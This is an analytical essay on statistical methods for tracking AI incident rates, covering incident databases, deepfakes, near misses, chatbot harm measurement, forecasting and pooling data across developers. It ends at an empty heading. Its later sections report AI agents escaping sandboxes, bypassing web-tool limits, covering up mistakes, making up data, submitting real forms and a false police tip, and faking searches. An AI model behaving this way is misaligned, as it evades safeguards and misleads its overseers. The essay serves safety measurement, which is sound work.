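Over the 48 months covered by California's mileage data, from December 2020 to November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles and the AI Incident Database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. Abraham and colleagues fitted a straight line to the monthly rates and found that the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. They interpret this as suggesting that growth in driving explains the number of incidents.

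That slope would mean the rate had roughly halved over the four years. But its p-value is 0.274, so even if the rate had never changed, a slope at least this steep in either direction would appear 27% of the time. The 95% range runs from a much steeper fall to a rise of about 0.9 incidents per million miles over the four years, so the result is consistent with vehicles becoming safer, staying the same or getting somewhat worse. Detecting a gradual halving takes about 196 incidents, and with 39 the chance of detecting one is about one in four.

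The incident count and the mileage also cover different driving. The miles were driven in California, but the incidents come from several places, and some involve Teslas under human supervision, whose miles California doesn't count as autonomous. If companies expanded faster in other states than in California, the calculated rate would rise even if no vehicle became less safe.

Without mileage data, the direction of the trend depends on how incidents are dated. Abraham and colleagues found that the count rose by about 44% every 37 months (p = 0.007) when they used the date of each incident. They had found a decline when they used the dates of news reports. They also report a straight-line trend of 0.006 incidents a month (p = 0.775). That slope roughly matches the 44% figure, but with 128 months of data and the variation they report, its p-value should be below 0.01. One of the figures is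 probably wrong or refers to a different period.

The record is more informative over a longer period. A rise of 44% every 37 months amounts to about a 3.5-fold increase over the decade, while Abraham and colleagues estimate that the numbers of vehicles and miles grew roughly a hundredfold. Recorded incidents per mile must therefore have fallen by a factor of around thirty, which is far too much to be due to chance. Some of that fall is probably a real improvement, but the press also seldom covers minor collisions involving self-driving cars now, whereas it did in 2016.

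The state's own record is much better suited to finding trends. It has 793 collision reports, enough to detect a gradual 50% change in collisions per mile, if companies kept reporting them in the same way.

### The deepfake break

Deepfakes have more incidents but no mandatory record to check them against. Abraham and colleagues found 296 in the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025. They used a regression to predict each month's count from the date, public interest in deepfakes (measured by Google searches) and an index of exposure:

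log(expected incidents) = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × time² + b₃ × searches + log(exposure)

An algorithm then searched for dates when the gap between observed and expected incidents shifted to a new level. It found that the gap jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

The database has about 15 deepfake incidents from the five years before March 2022 and about 280 from the three and a half years after it. That increase is too large for any plausible amount of clustering to produce by chance. The researchers also varied the exposure index, the allowance for clustering and the sensitivity of the algorithm, and each time they found a low period followed by a high one.

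The date of the break is less certain. In one of those checks, the main break fell in September 2021. When the algorithm divided the record more finely, it replaced the March 2022 break with two jumps, in October 2021 and January 2023, and only the second took the gap well above its average. Changes in data collection make the date more uncertain. An analysis on the AI Incident Database's website attributes a smaller intake of reports in 2022 to limits on data collection rather than a real decline in incidents. A low intake in 2022 would make the 2023 jump look sharper and inflate any growth figure that starts in 2022, such as the 50% annual rise between 2022 and 2024 that TIME reported.

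It is hard to tell whether deepfakes became more dangerous per use, because nobody knows how many people make. Abraham and colleagues based their exposure index on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and bookmark projects with stars. They added up the stars for eight deepfake tools, halving the weight of each star every 24 months. This is a reasonable way to track interest in free deepfake software, but one person can make thousands of fakes without starring anything, and the index doesn't cover commercial tools. The researchers accept that their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk adjusted for exposure.

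In fact, the exposure index has little effect on the break. The researchers define excess risk as the observed rate compared with the expected rate, and exposure cancels out:

log(observed / exposure) − log(expected / exposure) = log(observed / expected)

The index can affect the result only by changing the expected count, and the regression's two time terms absorb most of any smooth growth in exposure. So it isn't surprising that changing the index didn't remove the break. The break means that the incident count departed from a smooth curve, which could happen because deepfakes became more harmful, more common or more newsworthy.

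A rate calculated from the index would depend on the index's scale, which the researchers set to run from 10 to 100. Exposure can therefore grow at most tenfold, whatever happened to the tools. Incidents rose 66-fold, from about 0.2 a month at the start of the record to 13.2 a month in 2025, so the calculated rate would rise almost sevenfold. If the scale ran from 1 to 100, exposure would grow a hundredfold and the rate would fall by about a third.

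The label for the most recent months depends on how the record is divided. Abraham and colleagues describe the whole period since March 2022 as "endemic and unmitigated". When they divided the record more finely, February to September 2025 had the highest raw count of any period, but its adjusted level was close to average and it qualified as "rare and mitigated" under their rules.

Their findings about policy are weaker still. They compared the three months before TikTok changed its rules in August 2020 with the three months after, and concluded that the change reduced deepfake risk (p = 0.002). The database was then recording only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so those six months probably contained one or two incidents. The same method implies that a Facebook competition to improve deepfake detection significantly increased the risk. Mengesha and colleagues, three of whom also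 worked on this study, looked at deepfake scams separately and judged that the available data couldn't support any trend.

### Can experts see what the statistics miss?

Abraham and colleagues accept that a statistical model can't recover the phases from the AI Incident Database alone. They argue that people who know an industry can do better by reading the cases, and they try this for autonomous vehicles without using California's data.

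They excluded the Tesla incidents because a human was supervising, and found that almost all the remaining incidents had happened in California. They then assumed that companies don't knowingly make their cars more dangerous, so big changes in the number of incidents must come from changes in the number of miles driven. On that basis, they identified three turning points: the first incident involving Waymo (another robotaxi company) in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022, and its exit in October 2023. They say that two of these match important shifts in the state's collision data.

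The reading found Cruise's suspension, which the algorithm had missed and which is clearly visible in Cruise's own collision reports. By a simple count, though, the reading did no better than the algorithm. The state's data has five breaks between 2019 and 2025. The two Cruise dates come six months and two months after the nearest breaks, while the algorithm, using the same database, matched two other breaks to the month.

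The test also wasn't blind, because the readers were writing a paper about the state's data and presumably knew what had happened to Cruise. In a fairer test, several experts who hadn't seen the collision data would each date the changes from the case reports, and their answers would be scored the same way as the algorithm's. The test would also need a less famous example, because Cruise's exit was such big news that many experts would already know the answer.

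The more serious problem is the assumption that the risk per mile doesn't get worse. Someone who makes it can work out from the incidents when driving expanded, but can't then use the same incidents to test the assumption. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reading identifies changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. That is still useful to someone building a baseline, because it shows when exposure changed and where an old baseline may no longer apply. However, it depends on news coverage of launches and withdrawals by a few well-known companies, and there is no similar record for anonymous users of deepfake software.

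### Dividing by the news

The OECD reports that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Its team has also described incidents as stable relative to the number of AI-related news events. With either finding, a rising count of incidents is not proof of growing danger. If newspapers double their coverage of AI, reported incidents will tend to rise too, and dividing by the number of news events removes that effect.

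The result isn't a rate of harm, because the OECD defines a news event as a collection of articles covering the same news. The denominator counts stories about AI, whereas a rate of harm would need a count of how often people use it. With the formula for recorded incidents in the numerator, the share is

exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × detection probability ÷ AI news events

Incidents as a share of AI news events would follow the rate of harm only if news events grew in proportion to use and detection stayed the same. Suppose people use AI twice as much, each use is as risky as before, and recorded incidents double. If AI news events also double, the share doesn't change. If they triple because of product launches and stock-market stories, the share falls by a third, although AI is no safer. A slow year for AI business news could instead make incidents look more common.

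A serious incident can lower incidents' share of AI news. A major accident may lead to parliamentary hearings, company statements and falls in stock prices, and the monitor could count each as a separate AI news event. It might then record one more incident and ten more pieces of other AI news.

The share also depends on how the monitor classifies stories. The OECD says in one place that it finds about 10 incidents and hazards a day among 1,000 AI events, and elsewhere on the same page that it finds 30, so the share is either about 1% or 3%. In November 2024 it replaced older machine-learning methods with language models, and has been relabelling earlier entries to match. Until it finishes, a change in the share around that date could come from the new method.

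Shares of news coverage are a sensible way to measure media attention to AI incidents. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some are growing as a share of coverage, while others come and go or decline. Because these are proportions, a theme's share can fall even as its number of incidents rises, if other themes grow faster. A developer could use these figures to see which kinds of harm journalists have started to notice, but not to set a baseline for its own agents.

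To support a claim that AI is becoming more or less dangerous, a record needs enough comparable events, a measure of exposure and a consistent chance that an event will be detected. Only California's collision reports come close to having all three.

| Record | Events | Exposure data | Is detection stable? | Trend claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, all types | 1,460 | None | No, it varies with volunteers and press interest | More incidents are reaching the record |
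| Its autonomous-vehicle incidents | 75 | California miles for 48 months, with 39 incidents | Doubtful over a decade | A large long-term fall in recorded incidents per mile, with an unknown part due to fading press interest |
| Its deepfake incidents | 296 | GitHub stars, a weak proxy | No, intake dropped in 2022 | Far more recorded incidents since about 2022, but no change in risk per use |
| California collision reports | 793 | Miles driven | Fairly, since reporting is compulsory | Moderate changes in collisions per mile in California |
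| OECD monitor | About 19,565, including hazards and duplicates | None, only AI news events | No, the method changed in November 2024 | Shifts in what the news covers |
| METR's catalogue | 44 | None | No, METR selects the cases | None, though it shows what agents have done |

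## Adding near misses and minor events to the count

A developer's own logs contain many events too mild to count as serious incidents. If the developer lowers its severity threshold to include them, it gets more data without waiting longer or asking another company for help.

Suppose the developer in the running example also logs 80 minor events a year, mostly agents that try something forbidden and fail. If every kind of event becomes 50% more common, the minor count rises from 80 to 120. By comparing the minor counts for the year before and the year after the change, the developer has an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Its serious incidents rise only from four to six, which an exact test would detect about 5% of the time. With serious incidents alone, the developer would need 19 years of data on each side of the change to have the same 80% chance.

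The lower threshold still needs a clear rule. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes guidance, published by three US agencies in October 2026, that defines a "control near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Two reviewers could easily disagree about what was foreseeable. A developer would get steadier counts from a narrower rule, such as "a safeguard blocked an action that would have counted as an incident".

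### What the minor events have to predict

The extra events reveal a trend in minor events. To learn about serious incidents from them, the developer has to assume something about the second term here:

serious incidents = minor events × serious incidents per minor event

If there is always one serious incident for every 20 minor events, a 50% rise in minor events means a 50% rise in serious incidents. But the developer can't easily check that the ratio is stable. With four serious incidents and 80 minor events, the true ratio could be anywhere from one in 8 to one in 73. Detecting a doubling of the ratio would take about 69 serious incidents, as many as detecting a doubling of the rate of serious incidents.

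A ratio that moves around a little is still useful. Suppose it typically strays from its long-run average by a fraction s in any one year. A year with M minor events then tells the developer as much about the serious rate as this many serious incidents would:

equivalent serious incidents = 1 / (1/M + s²)

| Typical yearly swing in the ratio | What 80 minor events are worth |
|---|---|
| None | 80 serious incidents |
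| 10% | 44 |
| 20% | 19 |
| 50% | 4 |

With a 50% swing, the 80 minor events provide no more information than the four serious incidents the developer already had. Collecting more minor events hardly helps, because even a million would provide only as much information as 1/s², or four, serious incidents.

### The accident triangle

People in industrial safety have argued for most of a century about the ratio of minor events to serious ones. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers later drew these figures as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the less serious accidents at the bottom would also reduce the serious ones at the top.

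In a later study, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) used records from more than 25,000 US mining establishments and found that less severe events did help to predict deaths. This is a good reason for an inspector to visit the mines with the most minor injuries. But a baseline also needs the ratio of less severe events to deaths at one site to stay stable while conditions there change.

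Other studies found the opposite relationship. Saloniemi and Oksanen reported in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents* (1998) that deaths in the Finnish construction industry tended to be less common when recorded accidents were more common. Barnett and Wang compared US airlines in *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000) and found that those with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths. I wouldn't read much into the direction of that result, since fatal crashes are so rare that a handful of them determine each airline's estimated risk. Careful airlines may also report more incidents. But the result doesn't support the idea that an airline's minor incidents are a good measure of its risk of a fatal crash.

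The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people, suggests why the evidence conflicts. An independent panel led by James Baker later found that BP had taken improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Most workplace injuries are from causes such as falls and strains, and preventing them does not keep a tower from being overfilled with flammable liquid. The ratio is more likely to hold when minor and serious events have the same cause and the severity of the outcome depends on luck.

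Some near misses in AI testing seem to fit that description. When Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent tests, it found that models had used various faults in its sandboxes, the sealed environments where it tests them. None of these cases led to a break-in outside the sandbox. Anthropic's severe incidents also began with a misconfigured test environment, so these events could reasonably go in the lower tier of the same count. A case of an agent inventing a figure in a report probably belongs in a separate count.

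### A fix that halves the wrong events

Suppose 40 of the developer's 80 minor events are agents deleting temporary files they were told to keep, and the other 40 are failed attempts to enter systems without permission. All four serious incidents are successful break-ins. The developer then adds a check that stops the file deletions completely.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| File deletions | 40 | 0 |
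| Failed break-ins | 40 | 40 |
| Serious incidents | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 84 | 44 |

The total has almost halved, and a fall that large would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. The developer could announce a statistically significant improvement in safety even though its agents broke into as many systems as before.

The number of serious incidents wouldn't reveal the mistake. If the serious rate had halved along with the minor one, the developer would expect two serious incidents a year, but there would still be a 14% chance of four or more. A combined total can also hide a rise in serious incidents. If they doubled from four to eight while minor events stayed at 80, the total would rise by only 5%.

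The developer avoids both problems by keeping a separate count for each type of failure. Failed break-ins stayed at 40, which correctly suggests that the risk of a successful one hasn't changed. Because each separate count is smaller, the developer needs about two years on each side instead of one to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% rise in failed break-ins, but that is still far fewer than 19.

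Even this count can mislead if a safeguard changes. If a new filter stops half of the break-ins that used to succeed, near misses go up by two and serious incidents go down by two, so a rising near-miss count may mean that the safeguards are working. Counting all attempts, successful or not, separates how often agents try from how often something stops them.

### What developers already measure in chatbot use

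Chatbot developers already count some mild or possible harms in large numbers. The best-known figure is OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, which covers only possible signs of psychosis or mania in the original post, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Gomez and colleagues label it as also covering suicidal thinking, but the post gives a separate figure of 0.15% for weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the two groups didn't overlap, the combined figure would be 0.22%, and anyone who compared it with an earlier 0.07% under the broader label would wrongly conclude that the rate had roughly tripled. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change such figures a lot.

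In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) published a more detailed measurement. They searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that the chatbot would distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest for this potential, from none to severe.

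Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as the chatbot confirming a delusion, was the most common of the three severe types, at 0.076% of conversations. The other two were rarer but still above one in 10,000. The study counted harm separately from these risks, using signs such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. It found signs of actual belief distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues treat these as probable lower bounds, since someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never go back and say so.

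A rate of 0.076% in 1.5 million conversations is about 1,140 cases. Two weekly samples of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 12%, which is too small for any developer to detect in its serious incidents. With this many cases, the rating method is a bigger worry than the sample size. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, so the model could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. If moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones, rating one in twenty of the moderate cases as severe would inflate the severe count by half.

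One week of conversations can't show a trend. The rise that Sharma and colleagues report comes from a different set of conversations, on which users submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common in these, particularly after May 2025. The timing matches the release of two new Claude models, but the researchers say they don't know the cause. The kinds of people who send feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

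The study also suggests that the ratio between minor and serious events could change with who uses Claude. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, signs of actual harm were more common when the user was vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. If more such people started using Claude, harm could therefore rise faster than potential. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if Claude were no safer for any user.

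*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, eleven of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, while the other nine changed by less. A change in the rate of one kind of misbehaviour is therefore a doubtful guide to changes in another. For the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. Keeping the same model therefore doesn't guarantee a steady baseline, though some of the variation may come from OpenAI updating the model's instructions.

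### The minor agent events of 2026

Agents also produce many minor events, although the best-known count is hard to interpret. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 26 September 2026, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Her unnamed sources described these as cases in which models took steps that "outside evaluators would consider problematic".

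This very loose rule covers both failed and successful attempts to get around safeguards, in real use and in internal tests, including some tests designed to make models misbehave. Most of these attempts were not known to have caused harm. Neither company confirmed the total in the report, and the sources gave no breakdown, so the number of confirmed incidents behind the headline is unknown. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had published just six incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), these included models covering up mistakes, making up data and moving files onto the open internet without permission. The two figures were counted under different rules, and the larger one covers more than one company, so the gap between six and tens of thousands doesn't show that OpenAI hid the rest.

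Mills's sources also pointed out that the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small share of misbehaviour can add up to tens of thousands of events. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, though Anthropic had designed those tasks to be impossible to complete without escaping. At that rate, it would take about 670,000 runs to produce 10,000 events.

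Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October 2026 gives more detail about a smaller set of events. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the disclosure lists four types of unintended behaviour. In the cases Anthropic described, models ran commands on a university's server through a software flaw, submitted real online forms, reached public data without paying the usual fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their web tools. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that Anthropic considers these cases substantially less severe than the break-ins it reported in July and September, and is continuing its review.

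Press accounts of the disclosure give examples but not the total number of events or the number of runs searched, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. One type of event has a count from outside the company. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes a State Department spokesman who said that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications, all too incomplete to process. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but sometimes the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.

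Those 20 applications stem from one weakness in one testing set-up, so for a baseline they are closer to one event than to 20. If every underlying fault produced 20 events, a record of 200 minor events would contain only about as much information as ten independent ones. A developer that lowers its threshold should expect more clustering, because a harmless failure can repeat for months before anyone stops it; Hoefer dates the applications to between May and August.

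Minor events can also go unnoticed for a long time. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police system had marked the tip as spam. Nobody was hurt and no system broke, so nothing prompted anyone to look.

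Anthropic's response to these events has made them a poor baseline. It restricted live internet access across its internal tests, began removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around restrictions, and added tools to block similar actions. These precautions are sensible, but if Anthropic finds far fewer such events in 2027, most of the drop could be due to the restricted internet access. It would have to compare the number of events per run with live access, and there may be few such runs.

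### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A developer can also try to estimate a rare behaviour's frequency before it has happened. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model may give different answers to the same prompt. A prompt that produces a safe answer in a test might produce a dangerous one once in 10,000 tries. They call the chance of a dangerous answer the prompt's elicitation probability, which is much more informative than a single pass or fail.

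Their method measures the elicitation probability of each test prompt and looks at how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases. If p(n) is the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, the method assumes that for large n

−ln p(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. The researchers fit the line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

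Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability, p, of 1 in 100 million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The tenfold increase in prompts has halved −ln p, from 18.4 to 9.2. If −ln p keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 1 in 100, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a probability of 1 in 10. A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have produced no dangerous answers, yet someone who found the riskiest of the 100,000 could get one within about ten tries.

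Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all settings, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other forecasts must often have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole range of prompts. It also did well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, though a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent.

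Later work has built on this approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries to forecast the worst risk in the other 70%, and found the forecasts reliable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method to agents, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method that can penalise underestimates and overestimates differently. Unequal penalties seem right for safety, because an underestimate can leave a real failure undiscovered, while an overestimate mostly wastes auditors' time.

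### Why test rates may not carry over to use

Jones and colleagues assumed that prompts in real use would resemble those in the test, and they made forecasts only for use up to a thousand times larger than the test. Real use can involve billions of prompts, including some from people who change their approach when a model refuses. A forecast can also fail because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the runs in each group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

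They tried to solve both problems by building the test from real conversations. They picked user messages at random from conversations with an older model, removed everything after each message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted the misbehaviour in these replies, then measured the real rate after the new model's release. Predictions generally fell within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

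The simulation did less well when compared with simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave the better prediction in only 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average, although it was better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially. This suggests that a developer with a new release could start from the old model's rates and use the simulation to look for categories where those rates may no longer apply.

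The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools behaved. These differences matter especially for the incidents in the running example, because agents depend on tools far more than chatbots do. If a developer used such a forecast as its baseline and expected four incidents a year, an error of up to a factor of five in either direction would put the true average anywhere from about one to 20. This range is even less precise than the one it would get from counting four real incidents.

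Simulations, like real records, contain few of the rarest failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for that choice. If the developer sampled risky conversations at 100 times their normal frequency, each failure in that sample would count as one hundredth of a failure. This could make the estimate far more precise, but only for failures that old conversations can trigger. A model with new capabilities may fail in situations that no earlier user created.

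## Combining counts from several developers

A developer can also get more data from other companies' serious incidents, without assuming anything about how minor events relate to serious ones. Suppose five developers each have a million agent runs and four incidents a year, like the one in the running example. Together they expect 20 incidents a year, so they would collect the 23 needed for a baseline in a little over a year, while one developer alone would take almost six years. If the rate then doubled at all five, they would need about 14 more months to confirm it.

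Even a simple comparison of the year before the change with the year after would have roughly a 70% chance of detecting the doubling, up from 13% for a single developer.

Pooling also makes a quarterly alarm faster. Together, the five developers expect five incidents a quarter, and an alarm that goes off at 11 or more has a 1.4% chance of a false alarm each quarter. If the incident rate doubles, the alarm has a 42% chance of going off each quarter, so the average wait is 2.4 quarters, compared with seven for the single developer's alarm.

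| Developers combined | Expected per quarter | Alarm at | False-alarm chance per quarter | Average wait after a doubling | Time to collect 23 baseline incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.9% | 7.0 quarters | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.7% | 4.7 quarters | 2.9 years |
| 5 | 5 | 11 | 1.4% | 2.4 quarters | 14 months |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 1.4% | 1.4 quarters | 7 months |

The first few developers to pool their counts shorten the time to an alarm the most, partly because the alarm can't go off in less than one quarter. Pooling also makes smaller changes easier to detect. Together, the five developers would notice a 50% rise after about seven quarters, which is how long one developer takes to notice a doubling.

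### If only some of the developers change

These gains depend on the rate changing at every developer. That might happen if they all started giving agents longer tasks or all copied the same training method, but a faulty model release would probably affect only the developer that made it.

If one developer's rate doubles and the other four stay the same, the expected total rises only from five a quarter to six. The combined alarm would take almost six years on average to go off, while the developer's own alarm would take seven quarters. If two of the five rates double instead, the total rises by 40%, and the two-period test needs about 280 incidents to detect a change that small. Collecting them would take the five developers 5.8 years on each side of the change, as long as either of the two affected developers would have needed alone.

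So each developer should keep its own alarm alongside the combined one. However, with five separate alarms set at four incidents, at least one would go off falsely in 9% of quarters. Setting each at five lowers that to about 2%, but a developer whose rate doubled would then wait 19 quarters for its own alarm to go off.

### When the mix of developers shifts

Adding developers' totals together can also create a false trend. Suppose developer A has 1 incident per million runs, developer B has 10, and neither rate ever changes. In the first year, A's agents make 9 million runs and B's make 1 million. In the second year, customers move to B, and each company's agents make 5 million.

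| | Runs in millions, first year → second | Incidents, first year → second | Incidents per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 → 5 | 9 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| B | 1 → 5 | 10 → 50 | 10 → 10 |
| Together | 10 → 10 | 19 → 55 | 1.9 → 5.5 |

The combined rate almost triples. By the two-period test, a rise that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons, and a larger sample would only make the analyst more confident of the wrong conclusion. The same error can also hide a real increase. If the runs shifted in the opposite direction, from 5 million each to 9 million for A and 1 million for B, while both companies' rates doubled, the combined rate would fall from 5.5 to 3.8.

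The combined rate is a valid measure of harm, because the public suffered 55 incidents instead of 19. A regulator might reasonably want to know why so many customers had moved to the riskier company. But the combined rate doesn't show whether any developer's agents had become more dangerous.

The remedy is stratification, which compares each developer only with itself and then adds up the results. For each developer i, take n, its incidents in both periods combined, and p, the share of its runs that fell in the later period. If its rate hasn't changed, about n × p of its incidents should fall in that period. If y is the number that actually did, the test for all the developers together is

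z = Σ(yᵢ − nᵢpᵢ) / √Σ nᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

A z above 1.96 indicates a rise at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. Company A had 14 incidents and made 5/14 of its runs in the second year, so its expected count for that year is 5 if its incident rate did not change. Company B had 60 incidents and made 5/6 of its runs in the second year, so its expected count is 50. The expected and observed totals for the second year are both 55, so z is zero. The standard deviation is 3.4, so the two companies would have needed at least 62 incidents that year for a significant rise.

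If every developer's number of runs stays the same, stratifying loses no precision. It also keeps a new developer's incidents from looking like an increase, as they would in a simple total. A developer that joins in the second year has no earlier runs, so its p is 1 and it contributes nothing to either half of the formula.

The same method works for types of activity. If a developer's users shift from its chatbot to its agents, its overall incident rate may rise even though neither product has changed. The analyst should therefore treat the chatbot and the agents as separate strata.

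### Estimating one developer's rate with help from the others

Stratification is used to test for a change in the incident rate, but a developer may also want a better estimate of its current rate. Its own record may be too short to provide one, and the average of all five developers may not describe it. In partial pooling, the analyst estimates each developer's rate separately and pulls it towards the group average, more strongly when that developer has less data.

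The standard version assumes that developers' true rates vary according to a gamma distribution, a family of curves for quantities that can't be negative. Two numbers, α and β, describe the curve, and its average is α/β. For a developer with x incidents in exposure E, the estimated rate is

(α + x) / (β + E)

Pooling the counts this way in effect adds α incidents and β units of exposure to every developer's record. With α = 4 and β = 1 year, each developer gets one additional year with the group's average of four incidents. A developer that had no incidents in its first year then has an estimated rate of (4 + 0)/(1 + 1) = 2 a year, and one that had ten has an estimated rate of (4 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 7 a year.

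| Incidents in one year | Estimate from own record, with 95% range | Estimate with partial pooling, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (0 to 3.7) | 2 (0.5 to 4.4) |
| 4 | 4 (1.1 to 10.2) | 4 (1.7 to 7.2) |
| 10 | 10 (4.8 to 18.4) | 7 (3.8 to 11.1) |

The group has less influence on a developer's estimate as that developer's own record grows. After four years without an incident, the estimate for the first developer would be 4/5, or 0.8 a year.

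The estimate gives a clean year only limited weight because a clean year can be luck. A developer with an average rate of four incidents a year will have a clean year about 2% of the time, and one with a rate of two will have one about 14% of the time. For the developer with ten incidents, the formula predicts seven next year even without a new safety measure. If the developer introduces a measure and then has seven incidents, the fall from ten doesn't show that the measure worked.

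The values of α and β come from the spread of the developers' counts. Chance alone gives counts a variance equal to their mean, and real differences between developers add to it:

variance = mean + mean²/α

If the yearly counts average 4 and their variance is 8, then α = 16/(8 − 4) = 4 and β = 4/4 = 1 year. If the variance were 4, chance would explain all the spread, and the best estimate for every developer would be the group average. A variance of 20 would imply large real differences between developers, and the estimate for the developer with ten incidents would be 8.8.

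Five developers are too few to measure this spread well. Even if all five had the same true rate, their counts would have a variance of 8 or more about 9% of the time. It would be sensible to try several values of α and report how much the estimates change.

### A weak test of similarity

Analysts often check first whether the developers' rates are similar enough to combine. The usual check compares each developer's count, y, with the count, e, that it would have at the group's average rate:

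χ² = Σ(yᵢ − eᵢ)² / eᵢ

For five developers, a result above 9.49 would occur less than 5% of the time if their rates were the same.

Suppose five developers with equal exposure have 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 incidents in a year. If they all have the same underlying incident rate, the expected count for each is 4, and χ² is (9 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 9)/4 = 6.5. The last developer had seven times as many incidents as the first, but developers with equal rates would produce a spread at least this wide about 16% of the time, so the test doesn't reject the hypothesis that all five rates are the same.

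The test would also usually miss real differences between developers. If true rates varied as they do with α = 4 and β = 1, so that some developers had two incidents a year and others six or more, the test would detect the variation only about 30% of the time with one year of data from five developers. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about five years of data. The pooled baseline would have been ready almost four years earlier, so waiting for the test would lose most of the benefit of pooling.

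A passed test is therefore a poor reason to merge the counts. Stratification and partial pooling are both safer defaults, because stratification doesn't require the developers' rates to be similar and partial pooling estimates how much the rates differ.

For detecting a trend, it matters more whether the developers' rates changed by the same factor, but this is even harder to check. To distinguish a developer whose rate doubled from one whose rate stayed the same, with 80% power, each would need about 57 incidents before the change, which takes 14 years at four incidents a year. In practice, the assumption that the rates changed by the same factor has to rest on knowing what changed, for example that every developer adopted longer tasks in the same spring.

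### One supplier, four developers

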